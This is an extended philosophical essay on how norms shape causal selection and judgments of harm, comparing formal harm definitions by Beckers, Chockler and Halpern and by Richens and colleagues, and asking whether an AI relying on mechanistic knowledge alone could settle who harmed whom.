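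People may single out the unusual factor in some cases and the usual one in others because that factor is the more useful one to intervene on. Suppose two factors could have contributed to an outcome, and a listener who knows neither the causal structure nor how normal each factor is hears that it happened "because of A". Either the outcome required both factors and A was the unusual one, or one factor was enough and A was the usual one. In both cases, intervening on A would make more difference than intervening on the other factor, so the listener learns where to act without knowing which case it is.

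Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) formalize this idea in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*. In their model, "because" means only that something was one of the actual causes, without ranking it above the others. The speaker, who knows the whole situation, singles out a cause by choosing the most helpful thing to say to a listener who does not.

Their main example is a house with a thatched roof that burns down during a drought. Bob knows about the roof and the drought, but he doesn't know whether only the roof mattered, only the drought mattered, both were needed, or either would have been enough. If Alice says the house burned because of its roof, he can rule out that only the drought mattered. If she says it burned because of the drought, he can rule out that only the roof mattered. Each answer eliminates one possibility, but the answer about the roof is more useful if Bob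 is deciding whether to replace his own thatched roof.

Often the speaker doesn't know what the listener plans to do. For such cases, Harding and colleagues imagine the listener playing a "manipulation game". He picks one factor, then meets situations as often as they naturally occur, and scores a point whenever changing that factor would change the outcome. Suppose thatched roofs are rarer than droughts. If a fire requires both, a listener who picks the roof scores whenever there is a drought, while one who picks the drought scores only when there is a thatched roof. A helpful speaker therefore names the roof. If either is enough, a listener who picks the roof scores only when there is no drought, which happens less often than there being no thatched roof, so the speaker names the drought. This account produces the familiar pattern without making normality part of the meaning of "because".

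This derivation covers only statistical norms. In the pen story, both groups usually take pens, so the game gives little reason to name the professor. To explain that choice, the model would need a listener with another goal, such as getting people to follow the office rules. Harding and colleagues' framework allows for such goals, but the modeler has to specify them.

Harding and colleagues use the same flexibility to explain an example from the philosopher of science N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defect in the brakes, and a civic planner to the tall shrubbery at the turning. In their view, all four may be describing the same causal structure to people who need different parts of it.

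This purpose can remain even with perfect causal knowledge, since Alice already has that knowledge and selects a cause for Bob's sake. She also has to know what he knows and wants. If he were as well informed as she is, he would usually learn nothing new from the cause she names, although Kirfel and colleagues note that it could still save him a difficult calculation. A perfectly informed reasoner would therefore have a reason to select causes when talking to people, and might name different causes of the same death to different people.

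### Does the best intervention explain preemption?

The philosopher Enno Fischer has objected that the search for good interventions does not explain how people judge preemption. In the story of Assassin and Backup, a rescuer could have saved Victim only by stopping both men or pouring the drink away. People single out Assassin, but the aim of preventing this death gives them no reason to do so.

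Hitchcock and Knobe could answer that most poisoners have no backup, so stopping them is generally a good policy. But that answer works only as long as backups are rare, and people's verdict on Assassin doesn't seem to depend on how rare they are.

Kirfel and colleagues describe a similar problem for any account based only on future usefulness. If a patient takes an effective medicine but recovers for some other reason, the medicine did not cause the recovery, even though it may help the next patient. The urn experiment with the black ball supports the same conclusion. People seem to work out first which factors contributed on this occasion, and usefulness can at most affect how they choose among those factors.

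Harding and colleagues' model follows this order, because their speaker may cite only actual causes. They leave it to another theory to say which causes those are, so their account doesn't explain preemption, but preemption doesn't refute it either. Fischer's objection is a serious problem for the claim that the purpose of the whole concept of actual causation is to find interventions, but much less of a problem for the claim that this is the purpose of causal selection. A reasoner with perfect causal knowledge could presumably still tell that Assassin's poison was the one in the glass, whatever it wanted to change.

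### Does selection make causation depend on us?

If people select causes to serve their own purposes, causation may seem to depend on those purposes. Bebb and Beebee, as Woodward presents their worry, start from the houseplant whose death depended equally on Jack's omission and the Queen's. If people are right that only Jack's omission caused it, then the ordinary concept of causation does not treat all causes equally, and the difference between the two omissions has to come from something like Jack's promise. That threatens the view that causation is a natural relation, one that holds regardless of anyone's interests.

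Bebb and Beebee consider two ways to avoid this conclusion. People may be making a mistake about the Queen, or they may reject the claim about her because it would be misleading to say. Harding and colleagues' model makes the second idea precise by allowing "the plant died because the Queen didn't water it" to be true but unhelpful. The ratings can't easily confirm this. Participants in Knobe's factory experiment firmly rejected the claim that Jane caused the breakdown, but they may have thought it either false or beside the point.

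Woodward instead rejects the argument's assumption that there is a single concept of causation. People ask many different questions about the same causal structure, such as how much an applicant's race affects hiring overall, or how much it affects hiring other than through education. The answers can differ and both be correct. On his view, a judgment that singles out one cause answers another such question, such as which factor it would be best to change, given how often each occurs.

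The answers to other causal questions, such as how deadly a poison is, don't depend on frequency. People need these answers because they still hold in places where the frequencies are different. So the fact that norms affect one sort of causal judgment doesn't show that they affect every sort. Woodward adds that an answer can be objective even though our interests led us to ask the question.

This is a good reply where the purpose is clear and the relevant norms are statistical. If the goal is to save more lives and we know how common the two diseases are, it is a matter of fact which one we should prevent. The houseplant is harder, because Jack and the Queen could each have saved it by watering it. Jack is the better person to change only if we think people should keep their promises, or if we want neighbours to be able to rely on each other. Someone who cared only about the plant, and could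 reach the Queen more easily than Jack, would have reason to choose her, and could still agree with everyone else about what the plant's death depended on.

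## How do judgments of harm depend on what is normal?

Jack promised to water Jon's houseplant but didn't, and Jon comes home to find it dead. Jon may well say that Jack harmed him, if only in a small way. He is unlikely to say that the Queen harmed him, although she didn't water the plant either. In saying that Jack harmed him, Jon claims that Jack's omission caused the plant to die and that its death left him worse off than some default. The default is the baseline of action or well-being with which we compare what happened. Norms can affect both which event we pick as the cause and which default we use.

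Who made the promise affects which omission people call the cause. Bebb and Beebee point out that if the Queen had promised instead of Jack, people would be inclined to say that her failure caused the plant's death. Some philosophers would say that neither omission was a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock mention two who hold that when a neighbour fails to water flowers in hot, dry weather, the weather, not the neighbour, causes the flowers to die. On that view, neither Jack nor the Queen harmed Jon.

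### Would you have been better off without it?

The choice of default is easier to see in cases with only one possible culprit. *Some Acts Really Harm* (Eggleston, 2025) describes a case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross in which a doctor helps a patient who still ends up worse off than before. The patient is terminally ill and in increasing pain, and the doctor gives the best available treatment, which also causes pain, but less than the illness would have. The case is a counterexample to the simple view that an act harms you if you are worse off after it than you were before.

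The counterfactual comparative account avoids this mistake by comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. In the version stated by Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, an event harms a person overall if that person is better off in the closest possible world (the one that differs least from ours) where the event does not occur. De Villiers-Botha (2017), in *Harm*, reports that the philosopher Ben Bradley thought this was the most plausible account available, but that two problems were fatal to it.

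One problem for the counterfactual comparative account is preemption. Bradley imagines that Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did not harm him, which seems wrong.

The counterfactual comparative account also seems to give the wrong verdict when someone fails to give a gift. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him by keeping them.

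These problems need different solutions. For the heart attack, we can describe the causal structure in more detail. Let H stand for the heart attack and C for the cannonball hitting Batman:

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S = H | The heart attack kills Batman if he has one |
| K = C ∧ ¬S | The cannonball kills him if it hits him and the heart attack has not killed him |
| D = S ∨ K | Batman dies if either of them kills him |

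If we set H to 0, the cannonball kills Batman, so D is still 1. But the cannonball did not kill him, and if we hold K at its actual value of 0 while setting H to 0, D becomes 0 and he lives. Theories of actual causation that allow this step count the heart attack as the cause of his death without appealing to a norm.

More detail doesn't help with the golf clubs. Robin gets them only if Batman hands them over, and the same simple dependence holds in cases where withholding something clearly does harm someone. To distinguish the golf club case from those, we need to know what Robin could expect.

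### A definition with a default utility

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with both problems in one definition. They give each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 that usually represents how good the outcome is for the person in question, and they add a default utility, d. Suppose that the event X = x actually happened and the outcome was O = o. The event harmed the person if there is an alternative x′ for which the first two of these clauses hold, and it *strictly* harmed the person if all three hold for the same alternative:

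| Clause | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | u(O = o) < d | The actual outcome is worse for the person than the default |
| H2 | X = x rather than X = x′ causes O = o rather than some O = o′, and u(O = o) < u(O = o′) | The event, as opposed to the alternative, caused this outcome as opposed to a better one |
| H3 | u(O = o) ≤ u(O = o″), where o″ is the outcome that would have followed from X = x′ | The alternative would not have led to anything worse |

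"Causes" in H2 has a technical meaning, which Halpern developed in earlier work. To test for causation, we replace x with x′ and may hold other variables at their actual values. The heart attack passes H2 because we may hold other variables fixed in this way. It also passes H1, if we take being alive as the default, and H3, because the cannonball would have left Batman no worse off than the heart attack did.

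H2 excludes some cases that satisfy H1. Suppose a patient will die without successful surgery, but surgery can only relieve the disease for a while. A successful operation leaves the patient worse off than the default of being alive and healthy, so H1 holds. But it would be odd to say the surgeon harmed the patient, and H2 rules this out because no alternative would have led to a better outcome.

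For the golf clubs, H2 holds but H1 may not. Beckers and colleagues set the default at the utility of having no clubs, since nothing in the story suggests that Robin is entitled to expect any. They then change the story so that Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. Receiving clubs is then a plausible default. They make the same point with a case in which Batman considers tipping a waiter but decides to keep the money.

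| Case | Default | Is the outcome below it? | Did Batman harm him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, no history of gifts | No clubs | No | No |
| Robin, clubs every season | Clubs | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter in the United States | A tip | Yes | Yes |
| Waiter in a European country where nobody expects tips | No tip | No | No |

All four cases have the same causal structure, and we can give them the same utilities. Only the default differs.

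Both kinds of norm seem to affect these defaults. The phrase "entitled to expect" sounds prescriptive, but the American waiter has a complaint partly because he almost always gets a tip. In these examples, what usually happens is mostly also what people think ought to happen. The two would differ if an uncle had always sent birthday money he didn't owe, or if a restaurant's customers ought to tip but never did. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default in such cases, and they expect reasonable people to disagree.

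They see this as an advantage, because it lets them say exactly what a dispute is about. When people disagree about whether a doctor harmed a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life, they may agree on everything that happened but use different defaults. In another of their examples, a hospital uses an AI system that classifies brain scans more accurately overall than people do but misses some operable tumours, and a patient with such a tumour dies. The family compares the system's result with what a human would probably have found, while the hospital says that using the system is the best policy and that only outcomes possible under it should count. The definition can represent both positions, but it gives no reason to prefer either.

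### The car that hit the fence

The third clause, H3, matters when an act causes an injury and prevents a worse one. An autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It could alert Bob, the driver, but its built-in standard assumes that a driver needs 10 seconds to react, and the collision is only 8 seconds away. The car steers into the safety fence and Bob is injured. If it had kept going, he would have been injured much more severely. Beckers and colleagues use these equations, where C stands for the presence of the stationary car:

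| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F = C | The system steers towards the fence if there is a stationary car |
| FH = F | The car hits the fence if the system steers towards it |
| CH = C ∧ ¬FH | The car hits the stationary car if there is one and the fence has not stopped it |
| O = 1, 0.5 or 0 | Bob is unhurt if the car hits nothing, mildly hurt if it hits the fence, and badly hurt if it hits the stationary car |

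The utility of each outcome is the value of O. If the default is that Bob is unhurt, H1 holds, since the actual utility of 0.5 is less than the default of 1. To test H2, we set F to 0 and hold CH at its actual value of 0. Bob is then unhurt, so steering into the fence caused his injury and H2 holds. But if we set F to 0 and hold nothing fixed, the car hits the stationary car and O is 0, which is worse than what happened, so H3 fails. The system therefore harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified.

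Bob says that if the system had alerted him, he would have swerved round the stationary car and back into his lane. We represent his view by giving F a third value for alerting the driver. If he is right about his driving, this alternative leaves him unhurt, so all three clauses hold and the system strictly harmed him. Bob and the manufacturer can agree about the default and the outcome of each option, but they disagree about which options to compare. The manufacturer left out the alert because of a standard about drivers' reaction times. So a rule can affect a judgment of harm by limiting which alternatives are considered, as well as by setting the default.

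Both choices matter in a rescue described by the philosopher Seana Shiffrin. Betty is drowning in a fast river, and Veronica pulls her out by the arm, breaking it. If the only alternative is to leave Betty in the water, Veronica did not harm her. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking the arm, the answer depends on the default. If the default is a rescue that leaves her uninjured, Betty suffered harm. But Beckers and colleagues think drowning is an equally defensible default, since getting out alive is presumably all that matters to someone in Betty's position.

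### A default action instead

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default *action*. They ask how much better off the person would have been if the agent had taken the default action, and count the answer as zero if the person would have been no better off. When several outcomes could have followed from the default action, they average over them:

harm = average of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

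Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment 80% survive, so survival rates alone give no reason to prefer one. But Treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived without it. With a utility of 1 for living and 0 for dying, the expected harm is the probability that a patient dies who would have lived under the default action. If the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of all patients would recover untreated and a fifth are allergic to it.

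The first row of the table gives these results. The other rows apply the same calculation to the same patients with a different default.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of Treatment 1 | Harm of Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

The default matters even more when someone acts on these figures. Richens and colleagues propose that an algorithm should subtract a penalty for expected harm from each option's expected utility. If the penalty equals the expected harm and the default is no treatment, Treatment 1 scores 0.80 and Treatment 2 scores 0.70. If the default is Treatment 2, the scores are 0.64 and 0.80. The algorithm would then choose Treatment 2, which kills people who would otherwise have recovered, although nothing about the drugs or the patients has changed. Richens and colleagues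 prove that such an algorithm never chooses a needlessly harmful option, but their proof defines harm relative to the chosen default.

Beckers and colleagues object that comparing against a default action gives the wrong answer when someone does harm by doing the normal thing. A doctor follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the harm counts as zero, as in the last cell of the table. A default utility avoids this problem because the patient can fall below it regardless of the guidelines.

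Richens and colleagues reply that the default action is just a baseline for comparison and need not be the morally preferable action. When we ask whether the drug harmed the patient, we naturally compare it with no treatment, and by that comparison it did. They take Treatment 1 as the default in another example, where guidelines require a doctor to give it, but the doctor gives nothing and the patient dies. If a passer-by with no duty of care also gives nothing, the default is no treatment, and they conclude that the passer-by did no harm.

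These choices are all sensible, and the reply meets the objection. But it means that the guidelines set the default only when the doctor breaks them, and the formula doesn't explain why. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for finding the right default, and that people usually infer it from how someone asks the question.

### Back to the Queen

The doctor and the passer-by differ in the same way as Jack and the Queen. We can represent this difference by giving each person a default action. Jack's default is to water the plant, because he promised to, and the Queen's is to leave it alone. Only Jack departed from his default, so only he harmed Jon. The norm about what each person should do determines both who is responsible for the harm and what we compare the outcome with.

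A default utility can't do this by itself. Suppose we set the default at the utility of having a living plant, which Jon could expect after Jack's promise. The outcome is below that default, so H1 holds. But H1 is about Jon's situation, not who was supposed to do what, so it also holds when we ask about the Queen. H2 holds for her because the plant would have lived if she had watered it, and H3 holds too, so by this definition the Queen harmed Jon.

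Richens and colleagues make a similar objection with another golf club story. Alice has no obligation to give Bob her clubs, and she decides not to. Neither of them knows that Eve plans to rob Bob, or that she would not dare to if he were holding a club. Eve robs him. To say that Eve harmed Bob, we have to set the default above the utility of being robbed. But then H1 also holds for Alice, and since Bob would have been safe with a club, Alice counts as harming him too.

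Someone who wants to keep the default utility can add a norm to H2. Beckers and colleagues note that most of what they say would also work with other definitions of actual causation. Halpern and Hitchcock's stricter condition, for example, counts only possible worlds at least as normal as the actual one. That excludes a world in which the Queen waters a stranger's houseplant, but not one in which Jack keeps his promise. Norms about watering then determine who counts as a cause under H2, and norms about what Jon could expect affect H1. This gives the ordinary answer about both Jack and the Queen, but only because both conditions depend on norms.

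Each side also objects to how the other handles preemption. Richens and colleagues get the right answer by considering an action's effect along some causal paths and ignoring others. Beckers and colleagues object that this leaves the modeller free to choose whichever paths give the desired result. Richens and colleagues answer that holding variables fixed, as H2 allows, finds harm where there is none. Their example is a drowning soldier whose officer decides not to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter would have shot him dead if the officer had tried, and another shoots him dead because the officer doesn't, so the soldier would have died either way. But if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have saved the soldier, so by H1 and H2 the officer harmed him. Holding a variable fixed in the same way gave the right answer about Batman's heart attack. The soldier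 example is less clear than Batman's, however, because the officer had a duty to help, and some people may feel that he did harm the soldier.

Richens and colleagues have a better argument for leaving the choice of paths open. In one story, Alice steals one of Bob's two dollars, which prevents Eve from stealing both. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop her, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. The same equations describe both stories, yet many people would say that Alice harmed Bob in the first and not in the second. Richens and colleagues' explanation is that we consider only the direct effect of the theft but the total effect of the shot, because Alice fired it to spare Bob something worse. If the default is that nobody touches Bob, H1 to H3 imply in both stories that Alice harmed him but did not strictly harm him. Lowering the default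 in the second story to death by torture would make H1 fail for Alice, but H1 would then also fail for Eve if she had tortured Bob to death, so she would not have harmed him either.

### Does harm need a chosen comparison?

Bradley concluded from such difficulties that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. Beckers and colleagues quote him and disagree, but their work supports part of his diagnosis, because someone has to choose the utilities, the default and the alternatives before their definition yields an answer. They have shown that people can state these choices clearly, which is a good reason to keep the word "harm", but not that the facts of a case determine the choices.

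Norcross keeps the word "harm" but makes its meaning depend on a choice of alternative. As Eggleston quotes him, an act harms a person if it leaves that person worse off than "had the appropriate alternative been performed", and the conversation helps determine which alternative is appropriate. Norcross imagines that his father writes a will leaving him half of the estate. Without a will, Norcross would have inherited all of it, but he has been a bad son and deserves nothing. It can be true to say that his father harmed him if the conversation is about his plans for investing the whole estate, and that his father benefited him if it is about how little he deserves.

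Beckers and colleagues explain the American waiter's default by what waiters in his country can expect. For Norcross, the default depends instead on what the people discussing the waiter have in mind, so the answer to whether he was harmed could change when a different group discusses the same evening.

Eggleston finds this hard to accept because, if Norcross is right, someone could correctly say, "Yesterday I called the act a harming, and what I said was true, but the act was not a harming." Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, replies that the word "here" works the same way. Yesterday, in another town, you could have truly said "it happened here", although it did not happen where you are now. He adds that such shifts in the meaning of "harm" would be rare. If he pokes Eggleston in the eye with a sharp stick, in practically every conversation the act will be compared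 with an alternative in which Eggleston is better off.

Eggleston would prefer a default that does not depend on the conversation. He defends two, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing and what would have happened if the agent had not been there. Neither requires a norm. Norcross tests them with a case in which a scientist has wired a victim to a panel of 100 buttons. If nobody presses a button, the victim will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the suffering very slightly, each lower number reduces it a little more, and button 0 prevents it. A visitor takes over the panel and presses 99. If she had done nothing or stayed away, the victim would have suffered slightly more, so on both of Eggleston's defaults she benefited the victim. Eggleston accepts this and adds that it does not excuse her. Norcross thinks she clearly harmed the victim, because any ordinary conversation about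 the case would compare pressing 99 with pressing 0, which was just as easy.

The two candidate defaults can also give conflicting results. Norcross adds a bystander who would have pressed 0 if the visitor had not been there. Compared with doing nothing, the visitor still benefited the victim, but compared with being absent, she harmed him. Neither default supports Jon's complaint, because the plant would still have died if Jack had done nothing or had not existed. So we can choose a default without using norms, but then we have to give up some harm attributions that seem obvious.

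Norcross concludes, more radically, that once we know what each button does, we know everything that matters morally about the visitor's choice, and calling it a harm or a benefit makes no difference. However, he does not think the word "harm" is useless. Our moral concerns help select the alternative we compare an act with, and he thinks this explains why people generally care whether an act harmed someone.

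### From "caused" to "harmed"

The judgments about golf clubs, tips and buttons come from the philosophers and computer scientists who use them to test their definitions. Beckers and colleagues write that a given default "seems to us reasonable", and many readers will agree, but such judgments are much weaker evidence than the experiments on causal selection. Those experiments are limited in a different way, because participants rated who caused a problem and almost never who harmed whom. The closest they came to judging harm was rating their agreement with the sentence "Alex killed the mouse", and norms affected those ratings too.

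Richens and colleagues cite a 2007 study by the psychologists Waldmann and Dieterich as evidence that people are more likely to attribute harm to someone who causes it directly than to someone who causes it as a side effect. If they are, that supports the idea that people pay attention to causal paths, but it is little evidence either way on whether norms affect the choice of default.

Norms probably affect judgments of harm at least partly through the choice of a cause, because saying that Jack harmed Jon is partly saying what Jack caused. The size of the effect could be quite different, though, because a question about harm draws attention to the victim, whereas a question about who "caused the problem" assumes there is a problem and is only about where it came from. Answers to the second question therefore can't show how people choose a default.

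An experiment with the waiter could separate the two. There is only one customer, so participants wouldn't have to choose among several people. Researchers could vary whether customers at the restaurant usually tip and whether its rules ask them to, then have participants rate their agreement with both "the customer caused the waiter to go home with less money" and "the customer harmed the waiter". If the norms changed agreement with the second statement much more than with the first, that would be good evidence that norms affect the default as well as the choice of cause.

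## Would purely mechanistic knowledge leave harm undetermined?

People who say that Jack harmed Jon select a cause and choose a default, usually without noticing. Autonomous systems have no informal understanding of harm to guide what they do, which Beckers and colleagues give as a reason to define harm formally. Such a system might still know a great deal about what depends on what. A short argument suggests that this knowledge would not be enough:

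1. A harm attribution needs a selected cause and a default.
2. Norms supply part of both.
3. A mechanistic world model does not use norms to rank causes.
4. So an agent that read harm off such a model alone would have no determinate answer to the question of who harmed whom.

The agent in this argument knows that the plant would have lived if either Jack or the Queen had watered it, but it has no reason to call one of these omissions a harm and not the other. The argument has a gap, however, because if norms only partly determine what counts as the cause and the default, the other factors may be enough to settle some cases.

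### When every cause gets the same score

In the two-test model, norms affect causal strength only through the probability that someone imagines each event, so we can take them out and see what is left. The calculation here extends the formula from Icard and colleagues and is not a result from their article. When an outcome requires both C and A, both strengths contain the product P(C)P(A), which cancels when we subtract one from the other:

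strength of C − strength of A = P(A) − P(C)

The difference in strength therefore equals the difference in normality. When either factor alone is enough, the strengths are P(C) and P(A), so the difference has the same size but the opposite sign. In both structures, two equally normal factors have equal strength.

The table applies this to the forbidden prescription and the routine dose that together injured a patient.

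| Probability of imagining the prescription and the dose | Strengths if the injury required both | Strengths if either was enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9, following the hospital's rules | 0.99 and 0.19 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, equally normal | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.99 and 0.999, with most of the past known | 0.999 and 0.990 | 0.99 and 0.999 |
| 1 and 1, with the whole past known | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

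The last two rows describe an agent that uses its own expectations as the probabilities. If the past completely determines what happens next, an agent that knew the whole past would have been certain that the doctor would write the prescription and the nurse would give the dose. Both probabilities would then be 1, and so would every strength.

When P(C) is 1, the result is worse than a tie between causes. The agent never imagines C's absence, so it never tests whether C was necessary. It only checks whether the injury happens when C does, and the rest of the past guarantees that, so even the colour of the doctor's shirt gets a strength of 1. The correlation model gives no value, because a correlation is undefined when nothing varies.

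A defender of the two-test model could reply that this misuses it. The probabilities describe what people imagine, not what they expect, and a historian who knows exactly how a war began can still imagine that it never did. An agent with complete knowledge could do the same, but it would need some way to decide which departures from the actual past to imagine, and how often. For people, norms largely guide those choices. Without a substitute for norms, the agent could get any ranking it liked by choosing the probabilities to produce it.

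### How much can structure settle by itself?

Preemption shows that people can reach some verdicts without ranking anything. Beckers and colleagues describe a military drone that has to decide whether to bomb a suspected enemy camp. Two camps are close together, one holding refugees and the other holding rebels who are about to attack the refugees and kill them all. The drone bombs the refugees by mistake. They would have died anyway, but if we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them and remove the bombing, they live. The bombing therefore caused their deaths, and this verdict doesn't depend on anyone's rules.

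Causal structure doesn't determine the default so easily. An agent that compared the bombing with what would otherwise have happened would conclude that the bombing left the refugees no worse off. Most people would find that conclusion absurd, because they compare being dead with being alive. The model contains the information for both comparisons.

Beckers and colleagues mention an account that might avoid the need for a default. It says that an event harms someone if it causes a state that is bad in itself for that person. Pain is a plausible example, and an agent could count painful states without comparing them with anything. A painless death is harder to fit in, since it seems to be bad because of what the person misses. Even with pain, the agent would still have to select a cause.

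More detail can sometimes replace a norm. In the story of the bodyguard who puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned, Halpern and Hitchcock used normality to explain why the antidote did not cause the man to survive. The definition of causation that Beckers and colleagues use allows several events to be a cause together, as long as no smaller group of them passes the test. If the model says only that the man survives when there is no poison or there is an antidote, the assassin's restraint and the antidote form such a group. The antidote then counts as part of a cause. But an antidote works by neutralising poison, and we can add that step. Let T stand for poison in the coffee, A for the antidote, N for the antidote neutralising the poison and S for survival:

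N = A ∧ T
S = ¬T ∨ N

There was no poison to neutralise, so the actual value of N is 0. If we set T to 1 and hold N at 0, the man dies. The assassin's restraint now passes the test alone, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause. A model that followed the chemistry would include N anyway, so a mechanistic agent might get this case right without knowing that poisoning people is abnormal.

A detailed model would include people's intentions, because plans are brain states that affect what people do. It would show that the murderer aimed at the victim's death, and that the doctor who failed to prescribe a contraceptive decades earlier had no idea it would happen. It would also show how robust each connection is. Woodward calls a cause robustly sufficient to the extent that it would produce the same effect under a range of other conditions, regardless of how often the cause occurs. A stab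 to the heart kills in nearly all circumstances, whereas the missing prescription led to a murder only through a long run of coincidences.

The match and the leaves look interchangeable in F = M ∧ L partly because the equation leaves so much out. The professor and the assistant also differed in many ways when they took their pens. But a complete model contains too many differences, and nothing in it makes intention or robustness more important than height or the order in which people reached the desk. Someone who decides that intention matters has added a principle that did not come from the causal structure. It could be a good principle, and it need not be a norm about what people usually do or ought to do.

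Even if intention and robustness were added to mechanistic knowledge, many ordinary verdicts would be missing. Neither the professor nor the assistant intended the shortage, and an unwatered plant dies just as reliably whether it is Jack or the Queen who doesn't water it. The first verdicts to disappear would be those about harm through carelessness, broken promises and neglected duties, which is a large part of what people complain about.

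McDonald's causal relativism describes the agent's position well. The agent has two true answers about who caused the shortage of pens, and no reason to give one over the other. It can't choose between them by comparing what happened with every possibility at once, because McDonald argues that no such universal set makes sense. For example, whether two railway tracks could both have trains on them at the same time depends on whether there could have been a second train, so any set of possibilities rests on some assumption.

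### Frequencies of what?

The agent could find frequencies in a mechanistic model or calculate them from it, and then rank causes by how often they occur, without using moral rules. For the forest fire, this would give the answer people ordinarily give.

It would first have to decide which cases to count. Suppose that nurses give the routine dose to half of all patients everywhere. Doctors at one hospital write the forbidden prescription for nine patients in ten, while doctors in the country as a whole write it for one in a hundred. These invented figures give the following strengths when the injury requires both drugs:

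| Cases counted | Forbidden prescription | Routine dose |
|---|---|---|
| This hospital | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| The whole country | 0.995 | 0.505 |

The agent would select the dose if it counted patients at the hospital, and the prescription if it counted patients in the country. It could also count only this doctor's patients, or only patients with this illness. As McDonald points out, choosing among such reference classes again depends on our interests and purposes.

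The laws in the model won't help either. Coulomb's law, Woodward's example, gives the same force between two electric charges no matter how often charges of that size occur. Normality can affect a model before anyone ranks the causes in it because, as Woodward notes, people may leave out extremely unlikely possibilities. A small model of a failed test has no variable for lions, though a complete model could include one.

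Woodward's reply to worries about objectivity suggests letting the agent's goal determine the reference class. An agent that wants to prevent the next injury at this hospital should count cases at this hospital. This works for goals that we can state without mentioning harm, such as reducing the number of patients who have a reaction to the two drugs, but not for the goal of not harming anyone. To choose a reference class using that goal, the agent would already have to know which acts are harmful, which is what it needed the reference class to find out.

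### Knowing a rule and following it

Norms are also facts of a kind. A complete model of the philosophy department would include the receptionist's emails, the professor's memory of them and what everyone would say about the missing pens. The agent could therefore know the rule as thoroughly as the professor does, judge better than he can how likely he is to break it, and predict that people will name him as the cause.

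An agent can represent a norm without being guided by it. An anthropologist can learn which cousins may marry in a village, and predict the scandal when the wrong ones do, without disapproving of the match. Likewise, a mechanistic world model may represent every rule people have, but by definition it does not use those rules to rank causes. The argument therefore shows what an agent could not do if it relied on such a model alone, but not that learning more about mechanisms would make an agent rely only on that model.

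In people, at least, theoretical knowledge doesn't seem to remove the habit of singling out abnormal causes. *Cause and Norm* reports a study whose participants included 327 people who were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy. In the story about the patient who recovers, these philosophers gave an average rating of 5.3 to the claim that the doctor who broke hospital policy caused the recovery, and 3.5 to the same claim about the pharmacist. In another story, a machine short-circuits when two wires touch the battery. They gave the misplaced wire 5.3 and the wire that belonged there 3.5. Many of them had presumably met the view that all the factors an outcome depends on are equally its causes, but they still singled out the abnormal one. They had a lifetime's human practice in naming causes, so this is only weak evidence about a machine, but it counts against the idea that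 understanding causal structure is enough to remove the habit.

An agent could also deliberately use the norms it represents, for example by adopting the rule that Jack harmed Jon if people in Jon's community, knowing the facts, would say so. That rule would give the ordinary answer about Jack and the Queen, but it would not give a single answer where people's moral views differ, as they do about abortion and euthanasia, or where an act follows one accepted norm and breaks another.

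People don't always have a single answer either, as with the untipped waiter or the will left by Norcross's father. If ordinary harm attributions were never fully determinate, the mechanistic agent would lose only the agreement people have in easy cases, where almost nobody thinks of blaming the Queen. With nothing but the model, it couldn't distinguish those cases from the hard ones.

### Could an agent do without causes altogether?

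So far the agent has kept causal structure, but the philosopher Bertrand Russell would have rejected that too. Russell (1912) claimed that physics had stopped looking for causes because "there are no such things". In a dictionary of philosophy, he found three definitions of "cause" that contradicted one another. He compared the law of causality to the monarchy, which survives "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm". According to *Causes* (1963), he wanted philosophers to stop using the word completely because of its misleading associations.

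If Russell was right and an AI's model of the world consisted only of fundamental physics, the model would contain no causes. Its equations would connect the positions and motions of things at different times without marking any of them as the cause of the rest. The AI then couldn't determine who harmed whom because it would have no causes to rank, whereas in the argument it has causes but no way to rank them.

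The usual reply is that anyone who acts needs causal knowledge, as the oat farmer did before changing the amount of fumigant. In Hitchcock and Knobe's example, a correlation between being beaten as a child and being violent as an adult would not by itself show whether stopping the beatings would reduce the violence. An AI that chose actions would have to know what they would change, though it might manage without causal knowledge if it only predicted the future.

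This reply explains why causal knowledge matters to agents without making causation depend on them. Hitchcock and Knobe point out that astrophysics includes causal relationships in which nobody could ever intervene. PhilPapers' *Causal Eliminativism*, a short summary of the debate, adds that Russell later became more accepting of causal terms in science. His present-day followers hold that causation is real but appears only at a higher level than fundamental physics. Their view still allows harms to have causes, because pens, promises and injuries also appear only at a higher level.

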